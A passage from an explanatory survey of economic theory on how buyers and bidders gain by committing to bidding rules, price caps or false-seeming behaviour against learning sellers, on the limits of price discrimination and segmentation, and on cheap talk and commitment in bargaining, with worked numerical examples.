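which rises from 0.25 at a valuation of 0 to 0.5 at a valuation of 1/2. The share of bids that reach any level *b* between 0.25 and 0.5 is then 0.25/*b*, so every reserve price in that range earns the seller the same from this bidder alone. A tiny extra incentive is enough to make the seller choose the lowest one, 0.25.

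The bidder now overbids when its valuation is low. If the good is worth 0.1 to it, it bids about 0.28 and loses money whenever it wins. In exchange, it faces a lower reserve price when its valuation is high. With one honest rival, Nedelec and colleagues calculate that the bidder's average earnings rise from 0.083 to 0.132, while the rival and the seller earn the same as before. The gain comes entirely from sales that the old reserve price had prevented. A bidder that knows the distribution of its rival's bids can extend the overbidding to valuations up to about 0.8 and earn 0.147. If all bidders use the method, there is an equilibrium in which they earn as much as in a second-price auction with no reserve price.

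The method also works in the posted-price example, where the buyer has no rivals. If the buyer commits to accepting any price up to the bids just described, the seller can charge 0.25 and always sell. The seller then earns 0.25, the same as with no plan, while the buyer earns 0.25 instead of 0.125. The cap of 0.1 gives the buyer more, 0.405, but cuts the seller's earnings to 0.09. A seller with a modest outside option would reject the cap but accept the thresholding rule.

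A seller has to collect honest-looking bids before it can set reserve prices, and overbidding during that period costs the bidder money without lowering any price. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (Calauzènes, Perchet and colleagues, 2019) studies a seller that first explores and then sets its reserves, against a bidder that uses the same strategy throughout. The paper proves that, if the competition is the same in both periods and there is no reserve price during the first, the bidder should threshold its bids when the exploration is shorter than a critical length and bid honestly when it is longer. With two bidders and the simple formula above, thresholding costs the bidder about 0.004 per auction during exploration and earns it an extra 0.048 per auction afterwards. The seller would have to explore for about 93% of all auctions to make honesty the better choice, which would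 leave few auctions in which to use what it had learned.

Calauzènes and colleagues also note that thresholding has a practical advantage over the theoretically best false distribution. When the bidder uses the best one, the seller's revenue has several local peaks as the reserve price changes. A seller that adjusts its price in small steps may get stuck at a peak that is bad for the bidder. As the leader, the bidder gains only if it can predict the seller's reply, so a slightly less profitable strategy that gives the seller's revenue a single, easily found peak may be safer.

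### Imitating a buyer with a different valuation

A buyer can use the same trick when it decides how much to buy. *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021) considers a seller who knows nothing about a buyer except what it learns from the buyer's purchases. The buyer, who knows the seller's costs, commits to behaving exactly as if it had a different valuation. The seller can't detect the imitation, so it sets the price that would be best if the buyer really had that valuation.

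In one of their examples, *x* units of a good are worth 64√*x* to the buyer and cost the seller *x*² to produce. If the buyer is honest, the seller charges 16 per unit and sells 4 units, so the buyer gains 64 and the seller 48. If the buyer instead pretends that the first 4 units are worth only 8 each and any more are worthless, the seller charges 8 and still sells 4 units, but the buyer gains 96 and the seller 16.

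The seller's rising costs stop the buyer from pushing the price any lower. A small increase in output beyond 4 units costs the seller about 8 per unit, so if the buyer pretended that each unit was worth 7, the seller would do best to supply only 3.5. Dawkins and colleagues prove that if costs are instead concave, meaning that each further unit costs no more than the one before, the buyer's best imitation leaves the seller with no profit.

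More flexible pricing helps the seller against honest buyers, but when the buyer can imitate another valuation, allowing any concave price schedule instead of a fixed price per unit changes nothing in equilibrium. With some intermediate sets of allowed schedules, the seller earns strictly less than with a fixed unit price. Dawkins and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, because a seller who can tailor its prices more closely to the buyer's apparent valuation is easier to mislead. The seller may be safer when it offers many different goods, since finding even an approximately optimal imitation is then NP-hard in general. As with the other hardness results, a buyer may still find an imitation that is good but not close to optimal.

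In all these models, the seller believes it is observing the buyer's valuation when it is observing a rule. The buyer becomes the leader without announcing anything, as long as it behaves consistently and the seller draws conclusions from its behaviour.

### Publishing how one bids

In a first-price auction, a bidder may want to publish its bidding rule, but only if its valuation stays secret. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (Wang and Tang, 2018) studies an auction with two bidders. One announces a bidding rule that gives its bid at every possible valuation. The other knows the rule but not the first bidder's valuation, and plays a best reply.

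Let both valuations be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without commitment, each bids half its valuation and earns 1/6, or about 0.167. The leader's best announcement is to bid 0 if its valuation *x* is below 0.567, and otherwise to bid

1 − 0.567/*x*.

Wang and Tang put the leader's average earnings at 0.22, though their formula gives a figure closer to 0.228.

It works because the announcement makes it pointless for the follower to compete:

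1. By bidding *t*, the follower beats the leader with probability 0.567/(1 − *t*). This includes ties, which the model awards to the follower.
2. If the good is worth *y* to the follower, it earns on average 0.567 × (*y* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).
3. For any *y* below 1, this falls as *t* rises, so the follower bids 0.
4. The follower gets the good for free whenever the leader also bids 0, which is 56.7% of the time. The rest of the time the leader wins.

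The follower benefits even more than the leader, with an average payoff of about 0.28. The seller's revenue falls from 0.333 to about 0.11. Wang and Tang interpret the leader's zero bids as a credible way to collude. On their reading, the leader gives up the good when its own valuation is lowest, and in return the follower stops bidding against it.

The commitment would stop working if the follower also knew the leader's valuation. A leader with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.29, and a follower who knew this would match the bid whenever the good was worth more than 0.29 to them. Hiding the valuation keeps the bid unpredictable, as hiding the coin toss does in a mixed commitment. A leaked valuation would therefore hurt a leader who publishes a bidding function much more than a buyer with a fixed cap.

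### How sellers can respond

The simplest defence is not to use a bidder's own behaviour against it. In a second-price auction without a reserve price, nothing the seller infers about a bidder affects the outcome, and Tang and Zeng prove that no false distribution does better than the true one under any such rule. But this gives up the revenue from reserve prices, and a seller with a single buyer would earn nothing. A seller can instead base each bidder's reserve price on its competitors' bids. A reserve price would be most useful when one bidder values the goods far more than everybody else, but Nedelec and colleagues note that this method fails in that case because it requires competitors with similar valuations.

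Deng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms*, designed auctions that use bidders' reported distributions without giving them a reason to lie. The bidders report before they know their valuations for the particular item:

1. Each bidder reports the distribution of its valuation and commits to bidding accordingly.
2. The seller calculates how much each bidder can expect to gain from an ordinary second-price auction.
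3. It sets each bidder an entry fee that depends only on what the *other* bidders have reported.
4. A bidder whose expected gain covers the fee pays it and takes part. The seller excludes the others, but still counts their bids when it works out what everyone else pays.

A false report can't lower a bidder's own fee, and a second-price auction already rewards honest bids. If all the bidders' valuations have the same distribution, the seller can set each bidder's fee equal to their whole expected gain from the auction. With two bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller would collect an average of 1/3 from the auction and 1/6 from each bidder in fees. The total of 2/3 is the full average value of the good to whoever values it most, and exceeds the 5/12 that Myerson's auction earns on average from honest bidders. The seller can collect this much only because the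 bidders agree to pay before they learn their valuations, and some of them will regret it.

When the bidders differ, the seller doesn't know how high a fee each will tolerate. The version that Deng and colleagues call Peer-Max multiplies the highest valuation expected among a bidder's rivals by a randomly chosen factor. With *n* bidders and a number *K* ≥ 1 that the seller picks in advance, it guarantees average revenue of at least the smaller of

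*W*/(24(*K* + log₂ *n*)) and 2^*K* · *S*.

Here *W* is the average highest valuation, and *S* is the average revenue of a plain second-price auction. Suppose a good is always worth $1,000 to one bidder and $1 to the other. A second-price auction earns $1. With *K* = 4, the guarantee is the smaller of $8.33 and $16. When bidders are evenly matched, the guarantee is far below what a second-price auction earns, so it matters mainly when one bidder values the good far more than the others. Deng and colleagues also prove that no auction of this truthful kind can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor, although the constants in their two results differ by a factor of about 1,500.

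Entry fees based on other bidders' reports don't help a seller who has only one buyer. *Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) proposes a solution for cases where the buyer knows the market better than the seller, such as when a dealer buys a painting from an heir. The seller obtains one sample from the distribution of the buyer's valuation, such as an independent appraisal or the sale price of a similar painting. The final payment depends on this sample, but the buyer must accept or refuse before seeing it.

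In the simplest version, a buyer who accepts pays 82.3% of the sampled value. The buyer knows the average, so this works like a posted price of 82.3% of the average, even though the seller doesn't know the average. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected payment is about 0.41 and the seller earns about 0.242, close to the 0.25 it could earn if it knew the distribution. For a broad class of distributions that includes the uniform, normal and exponential, this pricing guarantees the seller at least 77% of what a fully informed seller could earn.

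In other versions, the buyer also reports a number *x*. One of them charges

½(*x* + *s*²/*x*),

where *s* is the sample. In the uniform example, the buyer's expected payment is lowest, at 0.577, if it reports the true square root of the average of *s*², which is also 0.577. If it pretends that the market is weak and reports 0.3, it can expect to pay 0.71. Tang and colleagues show that the best design of this general kind, among those whose price never falls when valuations rise, guarantees about 79%. The sample must be something the buyer can't influence, so it won't do to use the same buyer's past purchases.

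These designs remove the incentive to misreport a distribution, but they assume that the seller commits to its mechanism first and that the buyer then accepts any offer better than no deal. A buyer already committed to paying no more than 0.1 on average would refuse the payment of 0.41, and the seller would sell nothing despite knowing the market. For sellers that learn their mechanisms from data, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes protection against bidders who deliberately corrupt that data as an emerging research agenda. It also cites work in which bidders learned to exploit a seller's updates without fully knowing its updating rule.

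## How much buyers lose when sellers learn their valuations

Few buyers can commit to a price cap or bid as if their valuations came from a false distribution. Most accept any price up to their valuation, so a seller who knows it exactly can charge that much and leave them no gain from the trade. Sellers usually have less precise information, such as a buyer's age or the size of the buyer's company. They can use it to divide buyers into groups and charge each group its own price, which economists call segmentation. Depending on how the seller groups them, buyers can end up worse or better off than if the seller knew nothing about them and charged everyone the same price.

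Buyers can gain because a single price is often too high for some of them. A seller with one price may prefer to charge $2 and lose everyone who would pay only $1. If the seller can identify a group with many of these buyers, it may cut the price for that group, and anyone in the group who would have paid $2 gets the discount too.

### The surplus triangle

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out exactly how far this can go. In their basic model, a single seller offers a good that costs nothing to make, and each buyer wants one unit. The buyers' surplus *u* is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, and the seller's surplus *π* is its profit. Let *π*\* be the profit from the best single price and *w*\* the sum of all the buyers' valuations. Then some segmentation produces *u* and *π* if and only if

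*u* ≥ 0, *π* ≥ *π*\* and *u* + *π* ≤ *w*\*.

No segmentation can break these limits, because buyers don't pay more than their valuations, the seller can always ignore what it knows and charge everyone the old price, and the two sides can't share more than the goods are worth. On a graph of *u* against *π*, the three limits form a triangle. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that some segmentation attains each point in the triangle, whatever the mix of valuations.

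Suppose a good is worth $1 to six buyers, $2 to another six and $3 to six more, for a total of $36. A single price of $1 or $3 earns the seller $18, and a price of $2 earns $24, so the seller charges $2 and makes a profit of 4/3 of a dollar per buyer across all 18. The six buyers who value the good at $3 gain $1 each, or 1/3 of a dollar per buyer across all 18. The other $6 of possible gains is lost because the buyers who value the good at $1 don't buy it.

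The most that buyers could get is $36 − $24 = $12, or 2/3 of a dollar each on average. Bergemann and colleagues show how to reach it. They put all the buyers with the lowest valuation in one group, then add the same fraction of buyers at each higher valuation until the seller is indifferent between charging the lowest valuation and charging the old price. They repeat this with the remaining buyers, stopping at the old price. In this example, the result is two groups.

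| | Valuation $1 | Valuation $2 | Valuation $3 | Profit at $1 | Profit at $2 | Profit at $3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Group A** | 6 buyers | 3 buyers | 3 buyers | $12 | $12 | $9 |
| **Group B** | none | 3 buyers | 3 buyers | $6 | $12 | $9 |

In group A, the seller earns $12 at either $1 or $2, so it loses nothing by charging $1. In group B, it charges $2. Its total profit is still $24. Buyers gain $9 in group A and $3 in group B, for a total of $12, twice what they gained under a single price. Nobody pays more than before. This result depends on the proportions of buyers in each group. With one more buyer at each of the higher valuations in group A, the seller would earn $16 there by charging $2 and only $14 by charging $1, so it would no longer offer the discount.

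Another way to divide the same buyers makes the seller indifferent among *all* the valuations present in each group.

| | Valuation $1 | Valuation $2 | Valuation $3 | Most profitable prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Group C** | 6 buyers | 2 buyers | 4 buyers | $1, $2 or $3, each earning $12 |
| **Group D** | none | 1 buyer | 2 buyers | $2 or $3, each earning $6 |
| **Group E** | none | 3 buyers | none | $2, earning $6 |

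If the seller breaks ties by choosing the lowest of these prices in each group, the buyers gain $12 again, but if it chooses the highest, they gain nothing. The seller earns $24 either way.

The general proof uses groups like these. If the valuations in a group are *v*₁ < *v*₂ < … < *v*ₙ, the seller is indifferent among all of them when the share of buyers with valuation *v*ᵢ is

*v*₁(1/*v*ᵢ − 1/*v*ᵢ₊₁),

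and the share with the highest valuation is *v*₁/*v*ₙ. For valuations of 1, 2 and 3 the shares are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, as in group C. Any market can be split into groups of this kind in which the old single price remains one of the best prices, so the seller's profit doesn't change. That gives the two corners of the triangle with the lowest profit. Knowing every valuation exactly gives the third, where the seller takes all $36, and mixtures of the three segmentations reach every point in between.

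### A correction, and markets with several products

The seller may have to randomise between equally profitable prices to reach some outcomes. In the 2015 journal version, Bergemann and colleagues stated that this is never necessary, because groups with one fixed price each can reproduce any outcome. Kuwahara's *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) gives counterexamples. Suppose half the buyers have a valuation of $1 and half of $2, and the seller tosses a coin to choose between charging $1 and $2. To reproduce this without a coin, the seller would need two groups with different prices but the same half-and-half mix of buyers. The original definitions identify a group only by its mix of valuations, so these would count as one group and couldn't have two prices.

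Kuwahara repairs the statement by attaching a price to each group as a label. The triangle theorem still holds. Even with the old definitions, fixed prices are enough to reach the whole triangle unless the seller is indifferent among all the valuations in the undivided market, as in this example.

The theorem fails when the seller has several products. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, consider sellers such as streaming services, which can offer a premium version and cheaper ones. They prove that if the seller would offer more than one version to the undivided market, no segmentation can give buyers the whole gain from everyone getting the best version.

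Suppose the basic version is worth $3 to half of the customers and $4 to the other half. The premium version is worth $4 to the first half and $8 to the second. The service earns the most, $5 per customer, by selling basic for $3 and premium for $7, and customers gain 50 cents on average. If everybody got premium, the total value would be $6 per customer, so the triangle would allow customers to gain up to $1 on average. But the service will sell premium to everyone in a group only if high-value customers make up at most a quarter of the group or all of it. Dividing the market into such groups raises its profit to at least $5.33 per customer. The best segmentation for customers leaves some of them with the basic version and gives customers 87.5 cents on average.

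When the seller can adjust quality continuously, segmentation may not help buyers. *Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions on demand and costs, every segmentation hurts buyers if demand, compared with supply, responds strongly enough to price. For example, when producing quality *q* costs *q*²/2, no segmentation helps buyers if their valuations per unit of quality are spread evenly between $2 and $3, but some segmentation does if they are spread evenly between $1 and $3.

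### Buyers who only partly know their own valuation

Buyers often have only a rough idea of what a good is worth to them, and sometimes this helps them. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, study a buyer who sees a signal about its valuation, such as reviews or a short trial. The seller knows how informative the signal is but not what it showed. The seller sets a price, and the buyer accepts if it estimates that the good is worth at least that much.

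Let the valuation be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the good cost the seller nothing. A buyer who learns nothing estimates 0.5, pays 0.5 and gains nothing on average. A buyer who learns everything also faces a price of 0.5 and gains 0.125, as in the posted-price example. The best signal is somewhere in between. It produces estimates between about 0.204 and 0.87, and the chance that the estimate is at least *s* is

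0.204/*s*.

The seller sells 51% of the time at a price of 0.4 and 34% of the time at 0.6. Its average profit is 0.204 at every price in the range, so it has no reason to prefer a high price. If it chooses the lowest price, the buyer always buys and gains 0.5 − 0.204 = 0.296 on average.

The price can't go lower than this. The buyer's estimates have to average 0.5, so if the lowest one fell, the others would have to spread out further to keep the seller indifferent. But estimates can't be more spread out than the valuations themselves. Roesler and Szentes prove that this signal is the best possible for the buyer and the worst for the seller.

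The signal helps the buyer only because the seller expects the buyer to have these estimates. It doesn't affect the buyer's decision, because the buyer purchases the good whatever the signal shows, including the roughly 20% of the time when the good is worth less to the buyer than the price. The benefit also depends on the buyer being unable to learn more after seeing the price. If the buyer could then check its exact valuation for free, it would refuse whenever the good was worth less than the price, and the seller would go back to charging 0.5.

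The seller also has to know how the buyer learns. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, consider a buyer who chooses its signal in private, before the seller names a price. When learning is very cheap but not free, the buyer ends up with almost the same spread of estimates as before, but the price is about 0.715:

1. Suppose the buyer expected to pay 0.204. It would privately find out whether the good was worth at least that much and refuse if it wasn't. This would raise its average gain by about 0.02, so it wouldn't stick to the original signal.
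2. The price therefore has to be one at which the buyer has nothing useful left to learn. With this signal, that price is about 0.715, because the signal never confuses a valuation above 0.715 with one below it.
3. The seller is willing to charge 0.715, since it earns 0.204 there as well. The buyer now buys only 28.5% of the time and gains about 0.04 on average.

If learning were free, there would also be an equilibrium in which the buyer learns exactly what the good is worth to it and both sides do better, but even a tiny cost of learning rules this out. A buyer who was sure that the price would be 0.5 would pay only to learn whether the good was worth more than 0.5. If it was, the buyer's estimate of its value would be 0.75, so the seller would charge 0.75 instead.

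| Valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both know the valuation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the buyer knows it | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The seller sees the segmentation that is best for buyers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The buyer learns partly, and the seller knows how | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| The buyer learns partly in private, at almost no cost | 0.04 | 0.204 |

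A buyer who plans to stay partly ignorant should therefore let the seller see how it gathers information. But a binding policy can do better than any of these arrangements. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) considers buyers who have valuations between 0 and 1 and accept any price up to their valuation. The paper proves that these buyers gain an average of at most 1/*e*, or about 0.368, whatever the distribution of valuations and however the seller divides them. A buyer bound to a public cap of 0.1 gained an average of 0.405.

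### Proving a valuation voluntarily

Privacy laws increasingly let buyers decide what sellers find out about them. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2022) ask whether this control helps buyers who can show a seller verifiable evidence. The buyer decides what to show, the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller can't commit to rewarding disclosure, and it draws conclusions from what the buyer withholds.

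When there is a single seller and buyers can only prove their exact valuation or say nothing, no buyer gains from having the choice. A buyer who proves its valuation pays all of it. Buyers who stay silent pay no less than the single price the seller would charge if nobody could prove their valuation. If the price for silent buyers were lower, everyone willing to pay more than it would stay silent. That group would include everyone who would buy at the original price, so the seller would profit by returning to it. There is also an equilibrium that is worse for buyers, in which they all reveal their valuations and the seller takes the whole gain from trade.

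Ali and colleagues compare this all-or-nothing choice to "track" and "do not track" settings. Apple's iPhone software, for example, has asked users since 2021 whether an app may track them.

Buyers can benefit from partial evidence, such as proof that their valuation lies within a certain range. Suppose again that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers with valuations of at least 0.5 pay 0.5, the seller's best single price. The seller's best price for everyone else is 0.25, so buyers between 0.25 and 0.5 prove that they are in that range and pay 0.25. Those between 0.125 and 0.25 pay 0.125, and so on. Nobody pays more than the single price of 0.5, and everyone with a positive valuation now buys. Buyers' average gain rises from 0.125 to about 0.167, and the seller's profit rises from 0.25 to 0.333.

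No buyer can do better by showing different evidence. A buyer with a valuation of 0.6 would like to pay 0.25, but can't prove that their valuation is below 0.5. Voluntary disclosure also can't produce groups A and B in the example with 18 buyers, because half of the buyers with a valuation of $3 paid $1 there and the other half paid $2, and all of them would have chosen the group that paid $1. If those 18 buyers proved ranges in the same way, the seller would charge $1 to the six with the lowest valuation and $2 to everyone else, and the buyers' total gain would still be $6.

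A buyer doesn't need detailed evidence to get a discount, as long as people with low valuations can set themselves apart. A student card is enough if students tend to have less to spend than other customers.

Competition makes even all-or-nothing evidence useful. Suppose two cafés stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1. Customers live evenly along it, and walking its full length is as bad for them as paying $1. Coffee costs the cafés nothing to make. If they know nothing about individual customers, each charges $1. Now let customers prove where they live:

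- **Near the middle**, a customer who lives 0.4 from one café and 0.6 from the other proves it to both. The farther café is willing to cut its price to almost nothing, so the nearer one can charge only 20 cents.
- **Next door to a café**, a customer who proved their address would pay almost $1, so they stay silent. The café knows that silent customers live close by, but not how close. It does best by charging them 50 cents, which is just low enough to keep the silent customers who live a quarter of the way along the street.

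Everyone pays at most half the old price. Ali and colleagues show that this pattern is fairly general. Customers with no strong preference reveal that they could easily go elsewhere, so sellers compete for them. Loyal customers conceal how loyal they are by grouping themselves with slightly less loyal ones.

### Evidence from real prices

The best-known field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that sells subscriptions to employers. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, had the company quote randomly chosen monthly prices to new business customers. They trained a model on the responses to predict a customer's price sensitivity from its features. They used the model to calculate the best single price and a personalised price for each customer, then tested these in a second experiment with new customers.

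ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month. The most profitable single price was $327, which raised profit by 55%. Personalised prices raised profit by 86% compared with the original price, or 19% compared with $327. After the first experiment, the company permanently increased its price to $249.

Personalised prices lowered buyers' total surplus compared with a single price of $327, although Dubé and Misra estimate that more than 60% of buyers gained. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of customers in the personalised group had a target price below $327. The losses fell on the customers willing to pay the most, who usually had more employees (about 20, compared with 10 for those willing to pay less).

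Buyers probably lost more from the higher single price than from personalisation, since the increase from $99 to $327 applied to every customer. To make that change, the company only had to learn what customers in general would pay, and it didn't need to know anything about individual customers.

A ride-hailing study described in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* supports the same conclusion. It covers a platform where drivers bid for riders. The researchers estimate that if the platform set uniform prices itself, its profit would nearly triple, riders' welfare would fall by a third, and drivers would lose about 75% of their profits. These figures are model predictions, as are many of the welfare estimates for ZipRecruiter.

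Dubé and Misra also simulated personalised pricing with only some of the company's data. Every version they tried left buyers worse off in total than the single price of $327, and some left them worse off than full personalisation did. A law that only limits which data a seller may use could therefore hurt buyers.

Regulators often have to rely on prices and sales from before and after a seller begins to discriminate, because they have no experiment. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows how much regulators can infer from these data if demand hasn't changed and the seller sets the most profitable prices. Suppose a seller with no production costs used to sell 100 units at $10, and now sells 75 units to one group at $8 and 40 to another at $12.

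1. The second group brings in 12 × 40 = $480. Since $12 is the seller's best price for that group, $10 can't earn more, so at most 48 of its members would have bought at $10.
2. At least 52 of the original 100 buyers must therefore be in the first group. They save $2 each, for a total of at least $104.
3. At any price *p* between $10 and $12, the second group would buy at most 480/*p* units. Adding this up over the price rise gives a loss of at most 480 × ln(1.2), or about $87.50.

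Buyers as a whole must have gained at least $16.50. If the seller had instead sold 50 units at $8 and 60 at $12, similar reasoning would show that buyers had lost at least $30. The prices are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell the cases apart.

### Who chooses the segmentation

The triangle shows what some segmentation could achieve, not which one buyers will face. A seller that collects its own data will want to move towards the corner where it takes all the surplus. A data broker has a similar incentive, because sellers will pay more for information that brings them more profit. A platform may be more generous to buyers if it makes its money by attracting them, and a privacy regulator can forbid some uses of data. Most of the buyers' gains in the theorem depend on someone such as a platform or regulator choosing the groups on their behalf.

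Even an intermediary that wanted to help buyers would find it difficult, because it would need to know their valuations and how many buyers there are of each kind. Buyers would have a reason to lie about their valuations, since those with a valuation of $3 would all like to be in group A. As Tekdir points out, a regulator or platform usually sets one policy for many markets and knows at most the range of valuations in each.

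Small errors can also cost the buyers a lot. If the intermediary puts one of the six buyers with a valuation of $1 in group B by mistake, group A brings in $11 at a price of $1 and $12 at $2. The seller then charges everyone $2, and the buyers' total gain falls from $12 to $6. A careful intermediary would leave some margin by moving one buyer with a valuation of $2 from group A to group B. The seller would then strictly prefer a price of $1 in group A, because it would bring in $11 instead of the $10 from charging $2. The buyers would gain $11 in total, and the seller's profit would rise to $25.

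The intermediary would also have to keep the rest of its data from the seller. In the original example, the seller would pay up to $12 to learn every buyer's exact valuation, as much as the buyers gain from the best segmentation.

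## Announcements, binding commitments and verifiable policies

A buyer with a public cap of 0.1 did better than any division of the market could make an ordinary buyer, but only because the seller believed the cap. The same goes for a responder in the ultimatum game who says "I refuse anything below 8" when the pie is 10. Suppose the proposer thinks that the responder will stick to an announced threshold *t* with probability *q*, and will otherwise accept 1. Meeting the threshold earns the proposer 10 − *t* for certain, while offering 1 earns it 9 with probability 1 − *q*. It therefore meets the threshold as long as

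*t* ≤ 1 + 9*q*.

A proposer will meet a threshold of 8 only if they put *q* at 7/9 (about 78%) or higher. At 50%, they would meet a threshold of 5 but not 6. The announcement gives the responder bargaining power only if something makes *q* high enough.

### Why the announcement alone achieves nothing

The announcement is cheap talk, since making it doesn't lower the responder's payoff or bind anyone. A responder who will refuse 7 and one who would take 1 both want the proposer to believe they will refuse 7. Both therefore make the same announcement, so hearing it gives the proposer no reason to change *q*.

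Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a speaker "self-signaling" if she wants the listener to believe a claim about her exactly when it is true. Their example is Sally, who knows her ability and is applying to a company with one demanding job and one easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she claims high ability either way and the company learns nothing. The responder's sentence is uninformative for the same reason. Ignoring cheap talk is also always an equilibrium for the listener, because a speaker whom nobody listens to may as well babble. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to ignore a speaker who has no reason to lie, but the responder has one.

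Even when valuations are secret, an announcement still fails if one side sets the price. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) describe a seller whose item costs her nothing with probability 60% and $40 otherwise. The item is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to the remaining 65%. If the two sides don't talk first, she charges $50 whatever her cost. On average, she earns $11.90 and buyers gain $2.50.

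A buyer could announce that he will say "B" if his valuation is $50 and "A" if it is $100 or $10. If he kept to this, the seller would do best to charge $50 after B. After A, she would do best to charge $10 when her cost is zero and $100 when it is $40. Her average profit would rise to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain to $2.70. But a buyer with a valuation of $50 would gain nothing by saying B and $24 on average by saying A. The seller expects him to say A, so she ignores the message and charges $50 as before.

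Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that with one good and a posted price, any equilibrium gives the buyer and seller the same payoffs as one in which their messages reveal nothing, however many rounds of messages they exchange. A buyer who could commit to a rule for what to say would do better. His best rule is to say A 37.5% of the time when his valuation is $50, just often enough to leave a seller with no costs indifferent between charging $10 and $50. His average gain would then be $5.40, and the seller would also gain slightly, earning $12.45.

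### When talk does change a bargain

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found a case in which talk matters even with a single good. The buyer and the seller each have a private valuation. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Before naming prices, each can say whether it is keen to trade. If both say they aren't, the negotiation ends. A party that claims not to be keen gets a better price if there is a deal, but makes a deal less likely.

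An invented example shows why buyers might be honest about this. Suppose saying "keen" leads to a certain deal at an average price of 6, and saying "not keen" leads to a deal half the time at a price of 3. A buyer with a valuation of 10 does better by truthfully saying "keen", gaining 4 on average instead of 3.5. A buyer with a valuation of 4 does better by truthfully saying "not keen", gaining 0.5 on average, because they can't profit at a price of 6.

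Acting tough has a downside here, and it is greatest for those with the most to gain from a deal. By contrast, a responder in the ultimatum game risks nothing by falsely announcing a threshold of 8, since the worst the proposer can do is offer 1 anyway. Neither side sets the price alone here, whereas in the posted-price bargain the seller picks her most profitable price after listening, so the parties can't use talk to agree on a price that she would want to change.

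There is some evidence of the same trade-off in real markets. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than other items, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. A round price seems to signal that the seller is keen to sell.

Talk can also help when the speaker doesn't yet know which answer will bring a discount. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, which cost $30 and is equally likely to be red or blue. Half of the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay up to $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest would pay up to $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and earns $8 on average, while buyers gain an average of 50 cents. If buyers name their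 favourite colour before they learn the car's, the dealer charges $40 when the car matches, because everyone will then buy, and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer then earns $9 on average and buyers gain $2. No buyer can do better by lying. But if buyers knew that the car was red, every enthusiast would claim to love red, and the price would go back to $46.

### A cost of backing down

A responder can make its threshold believable with a penalty for backing down, as the house buyer in Schelling's essay did with his bet. Suppose that accepting less than the announced threshold costs the responder *k*, and that its outside option is worth *w*. An offer *x* below the threshold brings *x* − *k* if the responder accepts and *w* if it refuses, so refusing is rational when

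*k* > *x* − *w*.

With no outside option and offers in whole units, a threshold of 8 requires a penalty above 7, because the responder has to be willing to refuse 7. A smaller penalty can leave the responder worse off than no penalty. If the penalty *k* is 5.5 and the responder announces 8, the proposer offers 6. The responder accepts, pays the penalty and ends up with half a unit, less than it would have had without the announcement. If it had announced 6, the same penalty would have been large enough to make it refuse 5, so it would have received 6 and paid nothing.

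Penalties that grow with the size of the concession have a different weakness, because the proposer can ask for a very small concession. If the responder loses *r* for every unit it accepts below 8, the penalty for accepting 7 is only *r*. Refusing 7 is rational only if *r* is above 7, so the penalty for the first small concession matters most. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, both bargainers make commitments that they can revoke for a penalty, and a standard formula for a fair compromise then determines what they agree on. Each bargainer's share rises with her marginal penalty for revoking.

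Often nobody knows in advance how much backing down will hurt. A union leader, for example, can't be sure how angry the members will be. The economist Vincent Crawford modelled this in 1982 by letting bargainers learn their own costs of backing down only after they have made their demands. His assumption can be applied to an ultimatum game in which the responder's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

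If the responder announces 8, the proposer can meet that threshold and keep 2, or offer 5, which the responder accepts if its penalty for doing so turns out to be below 5. Offering 5 earns the proposer 5 half the time, an average of 2.5, so it offers 5. The responder then averages only 1.25 after the penalty. If the responder announces 7 instead, the proposer meets the threshold, because keeping 3 is better than averaging 2.5, and the responder gets 7. Announcing 8 rather than 7 therefore reduces the responder's average payoff by more than 80%.

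### A reputation for possible stubbornness

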